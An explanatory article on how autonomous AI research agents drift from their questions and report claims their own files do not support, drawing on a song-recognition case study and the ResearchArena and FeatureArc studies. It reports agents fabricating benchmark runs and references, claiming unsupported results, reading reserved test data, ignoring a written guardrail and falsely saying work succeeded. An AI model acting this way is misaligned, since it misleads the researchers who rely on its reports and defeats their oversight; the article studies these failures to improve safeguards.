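# How autonomous AI research agents produce code and claims with no benchmark or theory behind them

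## What stands behind a research agent's code

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs code, and reports results over many steps with little or no human approval. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The software around the model, called the *harness*, supplies tools, files, a memory and rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it chooses the next action itself in at least one stage of research. A chatbot doesn't qualify when someone asks it for a script, reads the script and then asks for the next one, because the person is choosing each action.

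Automated research is older than language models. Two decades ago, the "Robot Scientist" program automated both forming hypotheses and testing them by experiment in yeast genomics. AutoML, a family of methods that search automatically for good machine-learning models, also came well before today's agents. Those systems worked in narrow domains, where there was usually a built-in way to check the results. Ding and colleagues say that language-model agents inherited the capability without the verification. These agents can write code for nearly any question, including the many whose answers nobody has a way to score. When answers can't be scored, agents tend to add code that addresses no stated question and to report results that their own files do not support.

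### The research loop

In an invented example, an agent is asked to improve a program that forecasts a city's electricity demand. The agent proposes a change, such as adding outdoor temperature as an input, and writes the code. The harness runs the program, which either crashes or prints numbers. From the numbers, the agent judges whether the forecast improved and whether temperature is the reason. Based on that judgment, it may build on the change, undo it or try something else. After tens or hundreds of rounds, it writes up what it found.

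A run's *artifacts* are the code, logs, data and result files it leaves behind, as distinct from the paper about it. *Provenance* is the recorded path from a number in the paper back to the run that produced it. Without that path, a reader cannot tell a correct number from a *fabricated number*, which no run produced, or a *misattributed number*, which is real but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run.

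Each round also starts where the last one ended, so the agent can *drift*, moving gradually away from the original question or method through steps that each look reasonable. After adding temperature, the forecasting agent might add a holiday calendar, then write a module that sorts holidays by type, and then study how holiday types differ between neighbourhoods, a question that has little to do with forecasting demand.

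### A loop with a benchmark

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch*, a very small version of this loop. The agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Karpathy (2026) describes three files that matter. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions written by the human.

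Every training run lasts five minutes, whatever the agent has changed, so that the results can be compared fairly. The score is validation bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. The score does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so the agent can change that too without distorting the comparison. The agent keeps a change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. It logs every attempt and starts again, completing about 12 runs an hour, or 100 a night.

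Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop*, for Fortune, that one such agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. About 97% of the experiments produced nothing worth keeping. The agent presumably had some reason for trying each one, but only the score separated the 20 improvements from the rest.

Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, soon tried the tool on a model of his company's data and reported a 19% gain from 37 overnight experiments. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. He is probably right that they were weaker, but both approaches rely on an automatic score. Karpathy advertises the method for "*any* metric you care about that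 is reasonably efficient to evaluate", so it requires such a metric.

### Two ways to reject an addition

A *benchmark* is a fixed test that can show an addition to be worthless, using data and a scoring rule the agent did not write. This independence matters because an agent that writes its own scoring rule can adjust it until the addition passes.

A *theory* here means a stated reason why an addition should work, specific enough to predict a result that could turn out false. "Temperature affects electricity use" is too vague to qualify, but it becomes a theory if the agent adds that people heat and cool their homes, so including temperature should improve forecasts in January and July and make almost no difference in April. If the April forecasts improve as much as the January ones, the stated reason is wrong even though the benchmark score rose, and the agent should look for another cause,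 perhaps future data leaking into the forecast. An agent that relied on the score alone would keep the change and miss the leak.

In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, Ju (2026) of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reports setting coding agents to speed up a program used in particle tracking. For each of 271,663 points in 12 dimensions, the program finds all neighbours within a fixed radius. The agents had to cut the running time while returning exactly the neighbours that a brute-force comparison of all pairs would find. Sorting points into grid cells shortens such a search because the program can skip distant cells. A five-dimensional grid took 409 milliseconds, against 360 at the start of that session, and the agent rejected it, although adding grid dimensions might be expected to shorten the search further. The explanation from profiling was that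 the processor was losing time to chains of dependent memory loads and uneven workloads, which extra grid dimensions do not relieve. That explanation is a theory in the sense above, since it predicts that other changes of the same sort will fail too.

In the same project, the fastest variant, which took 260 milliseconds, passed the tests in place at the time despite a bug. A later audit found that it added numbers in a different order, and the resulting tiny rounding differences changed which points near the edge of the radius counted as neighbours. The repaired version took 268 milliseconds.

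### What an imperfect test is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much even a flawed test can help. Suppose an agent proposes 40 additions to a program, of which 10 are useful. Without a test, all 40 stay, and three quarters of them are useless. A test that passes 80% of useful additions and 5% of useless ones would keep, on average, 8 of the 10 useful additions and 1.5 of the 30 useless ones. It would lose two useful additions but raise the useful share of what remains from 25% to 84%.

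The calculation assumes that the error rates stay constant, that additions do not affect one another and that each faces the test once. It also depends heavily on how common good ideas are. If only 20 of 700 proposals were useful, the same test would keep 16 useful ones and 34 useless ones. (Karpathy's trial on a larger model was a second check, though it tested his 20 changes as a bundle and could not vouch for each.)

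The least realistic assumption is that each addition is tested only once. An agent that fails can adjust a setting and try again. If each retry of a useless idea had an independent 5% chance of passing, ten tries would give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. About 12 of the 30 useless additions would then pass along with the 10 useful ones, and the useful share of those that passed would fall to 45%. Real retries resemble each other, so the chance of a useless idea passing would be lower than this calculation suggests. But the agent also reads its log and steers towards whatever scored well last time, which can raise that chance by gradually fitting the quirks of the test data.

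The usual defence is a *holdout*, data kept unseen during development and then used to test the finished method. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adds one to the autoresearch design. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asked an agent to combine the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into one forecast of euro-area growth. The agent made 661 attempts across three separate searches, all using the same data, which ended in 2016. Shin assembled the figures for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches ended, then scored each final method on them. The table compares each method's forecast error with that of a plain average of the forecasters' predictions.

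| Search | Attempts | Kept | Error on search data | Error on holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 42 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 61 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 46 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three methods did well on the search data but less well on the holdout data, which the search had not used. The third did worse there than a simple baseline. Late in that search, the agent had blended in a second statistical method, which improved its search score, but two earlier versions without the blend did better on the holdout. The holdout covers only 36 quarters, too few to rule out good or bad luck, and Shin concedes that the language model may have learned some of those years' economic history in training.

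Shin's logs also showed the agent drifting from its assigned problem. Its instructions were to find a way to set the two tuning parameters of one named method, and not to combine that method with others. They also encouraged "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. In the second search, the agent largely abandoned the problem and built a system that ranked forecasters and corrected their recent bias, which got the best score on both datasets. A benchmark doesn't prevent this kind of drift, because abandoning the assigned problem can be the quickest way to a better score. Shin could see the drift only because the loop had recorded every attempt.

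### When both are missing

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) names three favourable conditions under which autoresearch works: the agent edits a single file, each run is short, and the objective is computed automatically. All three are weaker in academic research, where the space of possible projects is open-ended, the importance of a result may take years to emerge, and no quick score measures whether a finding is new, correct and worth having.

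If the electricity agent were instead asked to "explore what shapes this city's demand", it might write a module that groups districts by their daily pattern, an index of "demand volatility" and an interactive map. Each would run, produce a figure and get a paragraph in the report, but no result could have shown that it should be removed. These are *ungrounded additions*, meaning features, modules or analyses that stay although no benchmark result, theory or source supports them. They aren't necessarily wrong. The district groups may reflect something real about the city, but nothing in the project gives evidence for or against that.

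Without a benchmark or theory, the remaining checks are whether the code runs and whether the report reads well, and both are poor filters. Running the code shows only that it doesn't crash, and language models reliably produce good prose whatever the state of the evidence. Adding an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's work, gives limited help. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* that a critic working from the text can notice that a claim seems unsupported but cannot establish whether the experiment ran correctly or the statistics are valid. Establishing that requires checking the data, the code or a formal proof. Without such checks, repeated criticism can improve the writing while leaving the central claims as doubtful as before.

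Without a score, an agent also lacks a natural signal to stop. Abdelmoneum and colleagues found that early versions of their system kept working long after the main results were in place, which wasted money and sometimes made the output worse through over-editing and drift. They responded by limiting repetition and adding *gates*, software checks that stop the work or reject a claim when a condition is not met. The gates can confirm that the required files exist and are consistent in certain respects, but the developers warn that gates cannot certify that the science is right.

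Outsiders also cannot easily check the work afterwards. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that the code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

One response is to find ways to score more research questions. Anthropic, reporting on its own automated alignment researchers, judged that such research is already practical where outcomes can be graded, and that the bottleneck is now designing metrics that agents can improve without overfitting. This approach is sensible for questions where a good metric can be found, but for others it risks replacing the question with a score that doesn't capture it.

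### Long chains, and the exception of mathematics

The risk of error also grows with each unchecked step. If a conclusion rests on 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. This assumes that the steps fail independently, that the conclusion needs every one of them and that nobody catches a mistake. The chance is higher if errors cluster because a single misunderstanding spoils several steps at once. If a check caught four out of five errors and the agent fixed them, each step would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 20 were right would rise to about 82%.

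In mathematics, a machine can check every step of a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, normally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a widely used program for this. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof by working with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) noted that there was no paper, only Lean code. The code was 17 million lines long. If each line were an independent step with a 99.9999% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about one in 24 million. The release included hardly any prose, and nobody could have accepted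 a proof that long on the strength of its prose alone.

Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. To check validity, they relied on Lean's *kernel*, the small trusted component that every proof must pass, and on several other independently written checkers. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that many checkers are used because a bug in one would hopefully not be in the next.

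Lean can check whether a proof establishes a given formal statement, but experts still had to vet the statement itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs such vetting before anyone relies on it. The same post mentions 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The checks also don't explain the proof, as Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, so mathematicians know that the theorem is true well before they understand why.

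No program can check a study of electricity demand by tracing every step back to accepted axioms, as a proof assistant's kernel does for a formal proof, because some of the steps are measurements and others are judgements about what to measure. The nearest substitute is for the agent to attach to each addition or claim an entry that names its evidence, which may be a benchmark run, a prediction that held, or a source. *Grounding record* is a descriptive name for such an entry, and projects also use other names, such as experiment card, research log and claim ledger. An entry is not proof, but it gives a reader something definite to check. A blank entry shows that nobody has yet given a reason to keep the addition.

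## A song-recognition project that drifted from its question

In 2026 Christopher Meiklejohn, a staff engineer at the delivery company DoorDash who also teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, set a research agent to work on a problem whose answers could be checked. He wanted a tool, SetScope, that would let Zabriskie, his small app for live-music fans, name each song at a concert by the band Goose while the band was still playing it. Without it, people watching a livestream have to wait for a person or an outside service to enter the title. But the agent spent weeks on improvisation, where there were no known answers to check its work against, and Meiklejohn discarded two polished bodies of that work.

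The app Shazam identifies a song by reducing a short excerpt to a fingerprint and looking for the same recording in its database. But a concert in progress has no earlier recording to match, as Meiklejohn (2026) points out in *Science at LLM Speed*. Goose might play a song faster or in another key, stretch the opening, or leave the written part for a long improvisation. SetScope had to learn from past performances which features of a song stay the same despite those changes. The past recordings were labeled with their correct titles, so its guesses were also easy to check.

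Meiklejohn supplied the objective, the recordings and the rules, and left the individual decisions to the agent. He has a PhD in software engineering and knew what a holdout was, but the pace was new to him. One prototype from his doctoral research had taken three months of full-time work, and writing the tests needed to try it on a single production application took another six. He estimates that agents could now produce a first version of much of that work in days, though he has not measured the speedup.

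### From songs to jams

He calls each sustained run a *notebook*, meaning the data, code, experiments, reports and decisions that accumulate around one line of research. In the first experiments, measurements taken from the composed sections seemed to distinguish one song from another across live performances. That suggested that the composed parts carry much of a song's identity, while the improvised parts account for much of the difference between one night and the next. This reasonable guess raised the question of what the same measurements could show about the improvisation, and that question took over Notebook 1.

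Meiklejohn's accounts of this turn don't quite agree. In *Science at LLM Speed*, he writes that he changed the task himself and asked the system to study improvisation. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) says that the agent began asking about improvisation after its early success, and that Meiklejohn let it continue because the reports came quickly and seemed to fit together. Only the second version is a clear case of an agent drifting, but in both, a person with the relevant training read the agent's reports and found the detour worth pursuing.

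After the detour, a setlist could no longer show whether the agent was right. It lists the songs the band played, but not the second when the band left the written song and began to improvise. Somebody had to define that moment before the agent could measure it. Meiklejohn says the new questions were more interesting than song identification and much harder to define.

### How a split by pairs leaks data

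One classifier in Notebook 1 took pairs of recordings and predicted whether both were performances of the same song. Meiklejohn had told the agent to keep training and test data separate, and the agent divided the pairs at random between the two sets. Individual performances often appeared in both sets, but the report showed a clean split because no pair did.

Ten performances make 45 possible pairs. If the agent holds out nine of those pairs for testing, every test pair must share at least one performance with the training data. Each performance belongs to nine pairs, so keeping both members of a test pair out of training would require holding out 17 pairs (nine for each performance, minus the one they share). With a random draw, both members will almost always appear in training, because a performance is absent only if the nine held-out pairs are exactly the nine that include it. A draw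 will produce such a set about once in 89 million tries.

This lets the classifier score well without learning much about songs. If it learns in training that A matches B and B matches C, it can infer that A matches C. It can also learn the quirks of recording A, such as the sound of the hall or the tuning that night, and use them when A appears again in the test. More data doesn't fix this. With 100 performances, each belongs to 99 pairs, so a random split that holds out a fifth of the pairs will almost certainly leave every performance in the training set.

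The remedy is to divide the performances before forming the pairs. Holding out three of the ten performances leaves 21 pairs for training and 3 for testing, and discards the other 21, which mix the two groups. The clean split loses nearly half the data and leaves a very small test set, so an agent trying to make the best use of its recordings has some reason to prefer the leaky one. When Meiklejohn corrected the split, the classifier's reported performance fell. He doesn't say by how much, only that some useful signal remained.

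Even a split by performance can go wrong if the software doesn't recognize that two files hold the same music. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, notes that one Goose show may exist as a paid download, an archive recording, a stream capture and an MP3 conversion, with the tracks cut at slightly different points. Comparing exact file contents would treat these as different recordings. Different songs from one night also share a venue, a crowd and a sound mix, so a classifier may partly be recognizing the night. He concludes that the right unit for splitting the data depends on the claim. A claim that a program can recognize a new performance requires keeping all copies of each performance together. Stronger claims about generalization require keeping whole shows or blocks of dates together.

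### The ninety-second detector

Later in Notebook 1, the agent built a detector for what Meiklejohn calls Type II improvisation, in which the band leaves a song's composed structure for open-ended playing. The detector compared the opening, middle and closing sections of each track. For tracks without information about the real musical boundaries, the code treated the first and last ninety seconds as composed and everything between as the jam.

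In a hypothetical nine-minute performance, the verses and choruses last until minute four, the band improvises until minute seven, and a composed ending fills the last two minutes. The fixed windows would label everything from 1:30 to 7:30 as jam, even though half of it is composed music. A key change into the bridge could then count as evidence that the band had left the song.

Meiklejohn then had the agent try the detector on 44 performances that had played no part in setting its thresholds. The method couldn't handle six of them because the tracks were too short. On the other 38, the detector repeatedly mistook changes within composed passages for open improvisation. He had already described the detector on a public webpage and shown it to two friends. After the test, he took the page down and stopped the notebook. The test is good grounds for dropping the detector, but he doesn't give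 an error rate or say who or what decided which passages were composed.

The ninety-second rule was a claim about the music, that nothing composed should turn up in the middle of a track. Listening to a handful of tracks would have refuted it, and the ones the agent had already used would probably have been enough. Meiklejohn makes a related point, that a perfectly isolated holdout would have given a cleaner estimate but would not have made the measurement valid.

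The test of the detector also could not validate the rest of Notebook 1. Earlier results had already influenced which features, thresholds and questions the agent pursued, and no untouched data remained to test the whole path. Information can leak from a holdout this way even if nobody copies a file. Meiklejohn gives an example in which the recognizer confuses the songs "So Ready" and "Arrow" during a test. He examines both songs, adds a measurement of rhythm, and runs the same test again. The test labels have now changed the program, even though they never entered the training data. Meiklejohn concludes that the recordings can still be used for an unrelated question, such as how to remove crowd noise, as long as no choices in the new work come from the old result.

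### Rules on paper in Notebook 2

Notebook 2 began on April 30, 2026, still on improvisation but with a written method meant to prevent a repeat of the earlier failure. Meiklejohn wrote that each song's music should determine where its jam begins and ends, and he warned against fixed ninety-second windows. He also assigned each song permanently to one of three uses: trying out methods, choosing among them, or a single final test that was to stay unopened until the method was finished. This division was stricter than the one that had failed because it kept all performances of a song in the same group.

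The agent's first implementation set the opening and closing regions to ninety seconds. Later analyses reused measurements already cut at those points, so someone reading only the later code might not have found the number. Notebook 1 was still in the project folder for reference at the start, and Meiklejohn says the new work inherited the default from it. On May 4 he told the agent to remove every Notebook 1 file. The agent removed the visible scripts, reports, figures and data, but the ninety-second rule was already part of Notebook 2.

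The final test was also compromised. It consisted of every performance of five songs, 25 recordings at the time. While the agent was still choosing its method, its analyses opened 22 of them, which were all the recordings of four of the songs. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing stopped the agent's code from reading them.

That left three untouched recordings, all of the same song. If each had a single yes-or-no answer, a method that was right half the time would get all three right by chance one time in eight. Even if the whole reserve had stayed untouched, it might not have been entirely new, because many of the recordings Meiklejohn divided up for Notebook 2 were ones he had already used in Notebook 1.

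He stopped Notebook 2 on May 6, after less than a week. By then the fixed windows were in analyses, figures, two draft blog posts that anyone with the address could read, and listening exercises he had sent to friends. He doesn't know how many people saw the pages.

A few mistakes were enough to cause all of this. The early success with songs became the reason to measure jams, and the ninety-second windows determined which audio was measured. The figures came from those measurements, and the posts and exercises came from the figures. Each step relied on the output of the one before it, and none included going back to the recordings to check whether the middle of the track really was a jam. Such errors are especially hard to notice from the reports, because results that share a wrong assumption tend to agree with one another. Meiklejohn had taken the reports' coherence as a sign that the work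 was sound.

### The files that outlived the purge

On May 17, after he had removed both notebooks from the project folder, an inventory showed that 1,120 generated files from the abandoned work remained in a shared cache outside the folder. Extracting measurements from audio is slow, so programs save the results in a cache and reload them later. The instruction to clear the project folder had not covered the cache.

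The files included 325 summaries of individual tracks, 320 sets of measurements taken in sliding windows, and 153 variants of jam measurements. Another 51 held the notes sounding in only the supposed jam sections, and the remaining 271 were other measurements. Meiklejohn cautions that the total mixes files left over from both notebooks, which were unfit for different reasons. Some files from Notebook 1 contained information from the leaked split, while those from Notebook 2 were based on the wrong idea of where a jam begins.

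A later notebook had already loaded 131 of the files while calculating one of its cutoffs. When Meiklejohn removed them, the cutoff changed only slightly and the affected results did not change materially. But he had to track down the files and repeat the calculation to find this out, and the agent had not recorded where every generated file came from.

The leftovers also undermined a check that had passed. It compared a value stored in the project's list of files with the same value recalculated from a saved baseline. The two matched, but the match wasn't independent confirmation because both values came from the same contaminated computation. In *Science at LLM Speed*, Meiklejohn suggests asking what information any check adds beyond what the process behind the result already had. This check added none, so it could have caught a corrupted file or a typing error, but not a mistake that both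 values shared.

### Describing a safeguard and enforcing it

Meiklejohn concludes, "A natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard. It cannot enforce one." The rules in both notebooks were good, but they failed because nothing happened when the code broke them. A working control is software or an access restriction that either makes the breach impossible or stops the run.

Such a control is easy to write for the leaked pairs. Before training starts, a script lists the performances on each side of the split and halts if any appears on both. Protecting the reserved recordings is mostly a matter of setting permissions, since the agent can't open files its account can't read. Leftover files take more work, because each generated file has to record what it was made from before a purge can find everything derived from the abandoned work.

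The ninety-second rule is the hardest to enforce. Meiklejohn says a run should have stopped as soon as its code contradicted its written method, but he doesn't explain what would have compared the two. A script could search the code for the number 90, but it would miss the same window written as 1.5 minutes, or a later analysis that loads measurements already cut at ninety seconds. Comparing prose with a program takes interpretation. A language model could attempt it, but somebody would then have to decide how far to trust the model's reading.

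His experience with the app shows both the value of enforcement and its limits. In *Babysitting the Agent*, a May 3, 2026 post about the coding agent that builds Zabriskie, Meiklejohn counted 52 new guardrails in fourteen days, each a response to something the agent had just done. Some block an action, such as uploading code when the local tests haven't run since the latest change. Another was only a form on which the agent had to tick a box saying it had attached a screenshot of the change working. The agent ignored it, even after Meiklejohn made the wording more forceful.

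Each blocking check worked against the failure it targeted, but then a different failure appeared. He logged 22 notable failures in the first week and 34 in the second. In about half of them (11 and 16), the agent had said that something worked and he found that it didn't. The rise suggests that enforcing many specific rules is no substitute for testing the result, though it may partly reflect more work or closer attention and doesn't show that the guardrails were useless. He saw the same pattern across four model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

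An obvious objection is that Meiklejohn could have read the code. He answers that if a person has to reconstruct every data assignment and numerical constant afterwards, the system has automated only the production of work for a human auditor. That is fair, but he could have checked part of the work without reconstructing all of it. He could have read the code that made one split, or listened to ten tracks with the supposed jam marked. Each check would have been a small job and would probably have exposed one of the errors that ruined the notebooks.

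The recognizer Meiklejohn rebuilt afterwards groups audio by performance and show before assigning it to any use, and looks for near-duplicates across sources and file formats. It withholds song titles until the predictions are in. It also keeps a permanent record of which version of the program was given access each time a test set was opened. Meiklejohn claims only that these controls let a later reader see which data was available and when, not that they prove a result clean.

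### Back to naming songs

After Notebook 2, Meiklejohn set improvisation aside and returned the agent to its original problem. On August 13, 2026, SetScope ran during a Goose concert in San Diego. The agent had developed it before the concert's audio or finished setlist existed, so this was about as clean a test as the project could get. For 10 of the 12 performances, SetScope proposed the right song at least once while the band was playing it. According to the series index, Meiklejohn also counted three times when it wrongly switched songs.

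"At least once" is a generous standard, because a program that ran through likely titles all evening could also meet it. SetScope made only three wrong switches, which suggests that it didn't do this. Twelve performances are also very few. If each were an independent trial, 10 successes would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Meiklejohn calls the evening a field test and says that the record is too incomplete for a whole-show accuracy score. The surviving log covers what reached SetScope's decision logic, but it doesn't show whether any viewer saw a guess. *The Whole Night* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes at length how the app handled the same concert but doesn't mention SetScope.

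He does not name the two songs SetScope missed. One may have been "Capsized", which Bernstein (2026), in *Goose Debuts Andrew Bird Cover In San Diego*, reported that the band played for the first time that night, so there was no earlier Goose performance of it to learn from. If SetScope did miss it, that is little evidence of how well it handles songs with earlier performances to learn from.

Even with these limits, the result is a different kind of evidence from anything in the two notebooks, because the agent had no influence over what the band played or the setlist that recorded it. However, each concert can provide this kind of evidence only once. As soon as the agent uses the errors from San Diego to improve the recognizer, that show becomes development data for every later version.

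The case rests entirely on Meiklejohn's account of his own project. He deleted both notebooks, so outsiders have little to check it against. Most of what he reports embarrasses him, which makes it more credible, but he is also writing a series with a thesis about safeguards and chose episodes that bear on it. He ran no comparison, such as the same project with rules enforced from the start, so the case shows that written rules can fail in these ways but not how often they do.

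The series, *The Machine in the Lab*, was unfinished when Meiklejohn wrote its undated index. The index lists Parts 3 to 6 as drafts in progress, although a version of Part 3 is dated August 21. Part 4 is to describe a review in which every check passed but the interpretation of the music was still wrong. Part 7 is to report on all eleven shows Goose played between August 13 and 28, and Meiklejohn was still collecting the results.

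## Coding agents that build more than they test

Meiklejohn's case covers one project, but two larger 2026 studies give some idea of how often agents build on work they haven't tested. In ResearchArena, agents chose their own research ideas and wrote papers about them. In FeatureArc, agents kept extending their own software without learning whether the earlier parts worked.

### 117 papers by three agents

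In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University present ResearchArena. They gave three coding agents 13 computer-science topics, such as compiler optimization and computer vision. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent attempted every topic three times and produced 39 papers, for a total of 117 at a cost of about $9 each.

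The agent chose the idea, planned the experiments, ran them and wrote the paper. Under short guidelines, it was supposed to state a hypothesis with a prediction that could turn out false, compare its method with at least two existing ones, and do an *ablation* of every new component, meaning a run with that component removed to see whether it matters. An agent that followed them would have had a theory behind its idea and a test of each new component. But the agent also picked the datasets and the measures, and the guidelines were only text, like the rules in Meiklejohn's notebooks.

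The researchers read the papers and found that each agent had a recognizable working style. Codex was a careful experimenter. Empirical studies made up 87% of its papers, many had a question for a title, and none contained a theorem. Claude Code was what the researchers call a full-stack researcher. It divided its work evenly between new methods and empirical studies, and its papers were the longest and had the most figures. Kimi Code was an ambitious system builder. It proposed a new method in 79% of its papers, often under an acronym such as CAGER or VAST, but its papers were the shortest and averaged less than one figure each.

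Two of the researchers together checked each paper against its code, logs and result files. The table gives the share of each agent's papers that had each problem, and two figures about how the agents worked.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and files disagree | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
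| Plan and execution disagree | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Planned experiments per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

The 77% for Kimi Code doesn't mean that 77% of its papers contain fabricated numbers. A paper counts if its numbers don't match the result files, if it describes a component that the code lacks, or if a setting in the text differs from the one in the code. An invented results table and a misreported setting therefore count the same. The reference rate also mixes citations of papers that don't exist with citations of real papers that get the details wrong. (One sentence in the study's introduction presents Kimi Code's 72% as the rate of mismatch between plan and execution, but the detailed results give 33% for that.)

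An *underpowered* experiment is too small for its claim, for example because it uses a single random seed, or one small dataset where several are usual. The label also covers papers openly described as pilots, as many of Codex's are. There is a mismatch between plan and execution when the agent leaves out something it planned, such as a comparison or an ablation, or when what it ran doesn't match what the manuscript describes.

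The cases vary widely in severity. In a Kimi Code paper on adapting image models, the agent wrote the benchmark scores into the code and produced each "run" by sampling random values around them. The paper also reported two analyses that appear nowhere in the code or logs. A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed results on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported results for only 20. Codex reported its work honestly, partly because it attempted little. One of its studies tested a single pretrained image model on one small dataset.

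### Why large plans outrun their experiments

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes a method with five new components. For each dataset, it needs one run of the full method, two runs of existing methods for comparison, and five ablations, which makes 24 runs on three datasets. An agent that only compares two existing methods on the same datasets needs six. If each run takes half an hour and both agents stop after four hours, the second agent finishes its comparison in three hours, while the first completes only a third of its runs.

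The agent could then reduce the method to what the evidence supports. ResearchArena's guidelines discouraged this. Agents were supposed to simplify an oversized plan before finalizing it, then execute every step and not "scope down". They were also supposed to draft the paper from the original proposal instead of starting afresh. An agent that followed this advice after finishing only some of its runs could easily describe all five components with evidence for only some of them. That shortfall could put the paper in three rows of the table, because the plan doesn't match the execution, the experiments are underpowered, and the text may describe a component that the agent never wrote.

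Kimi Code's figures fit this explanation. It averaged about 19 minutes of working time per planned experiment, against 74 for Claude Code and 72 for Codex. The number of planned experiments doesn't predict the mismatch by itself, since Claude Code planned nearly twice as many as Codex and had a slightly lower rate. But those two agents differ by only one paper (seven against eight), and three agents are too few to establish a pattern.

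When the researchers reran Codex on the eight topics that need graphics processors, with eight newer processors instead of one, its average review score fell from 4.50 to 4.26. This suggests that Codex's experiments were narrow because of how it designed them, not a lack of computing power. The researchers did not repeat the test with Kimi Code, the agent with the largest gap between its plans and its experiments.

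### Reviews with and without the files

An automatic reviewer from Stanford scored every manuscript from 0 to 10 without seeing any other files. Claude Code averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 that the same reviewer gave a sample of human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But this reviewer hardly separated the human papers that ICLR had accepted (5.59) from those it had rejected (5.34). Human reviewers' scores for the two groups were 1.52 points apart, though this comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted.

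The three coding agents then reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the code, logs and results. On average, scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. Acceptance required a score of 8, and no paper averaged more than 6.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford reviewer, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
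| Claude Code, with files | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex, with files | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code, with files | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Average with files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |

Access to the files can't explain the whole drop in scores, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. Codex was a far harsher reviewer than Kimi Code, which had the files and still gave every agent's papers higher scores than the Stanford reviewer did. A better test would have had the same reviewers score each paper with and without the files. There is stronger evidence that the files mattered in how unevenly the scores fell. Codex's papers seldom disagreed with their files, and their scores fell about half as much as those of the other agents' papers.

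Kimi Code's highest-scoring paper with the Stanford reviewer was one on privacy in compressed models, which received a 5.3. All three reviewers with access to the files gave it a 0, the score for trivial, wrong or fabricated work. But reviewers with access to the files may not check them. The score for the compiler paper that claimed 87 benchmark programs fell only from 5.6 to 5.3. At least one of its three reviewers must have given it a 6 or more, although they were told to reject papers whose numbers don't match the files.

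Both kinds of review also rewarded modesty. Zhang and colleagues observe that the automatic reviewers treated honesty about negative results as a strength, and they believe human reviewers would not. One Codex paper was presented as a pilot with 12 test items, which misleads nobody but establishes very little, and it still tied for that agent's highest manuscript-only score, 6.3.

### Extending a feature without feedback

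All three companies have released stronger models since that study. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a study by Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, tests ten newer agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its 73 tasks are drawn from the histories of 53 software projects. Each task follows one feature through two to ten stages, in the order the project's developers extended it.

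In the first stage of one task, the agent builds a command that starts a program run and returns its identifier. The second stage adds a command that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and the third lets the feature accept files. The agent sees one stage's requirements at a time and builds on the code it has already written. After each stage, hidden tests check the new behaviour and the behaviour that already worked. The agent never learns the results, and nobody repairs its code between stages. At the end, another set of hidden tests checks the whole feature.

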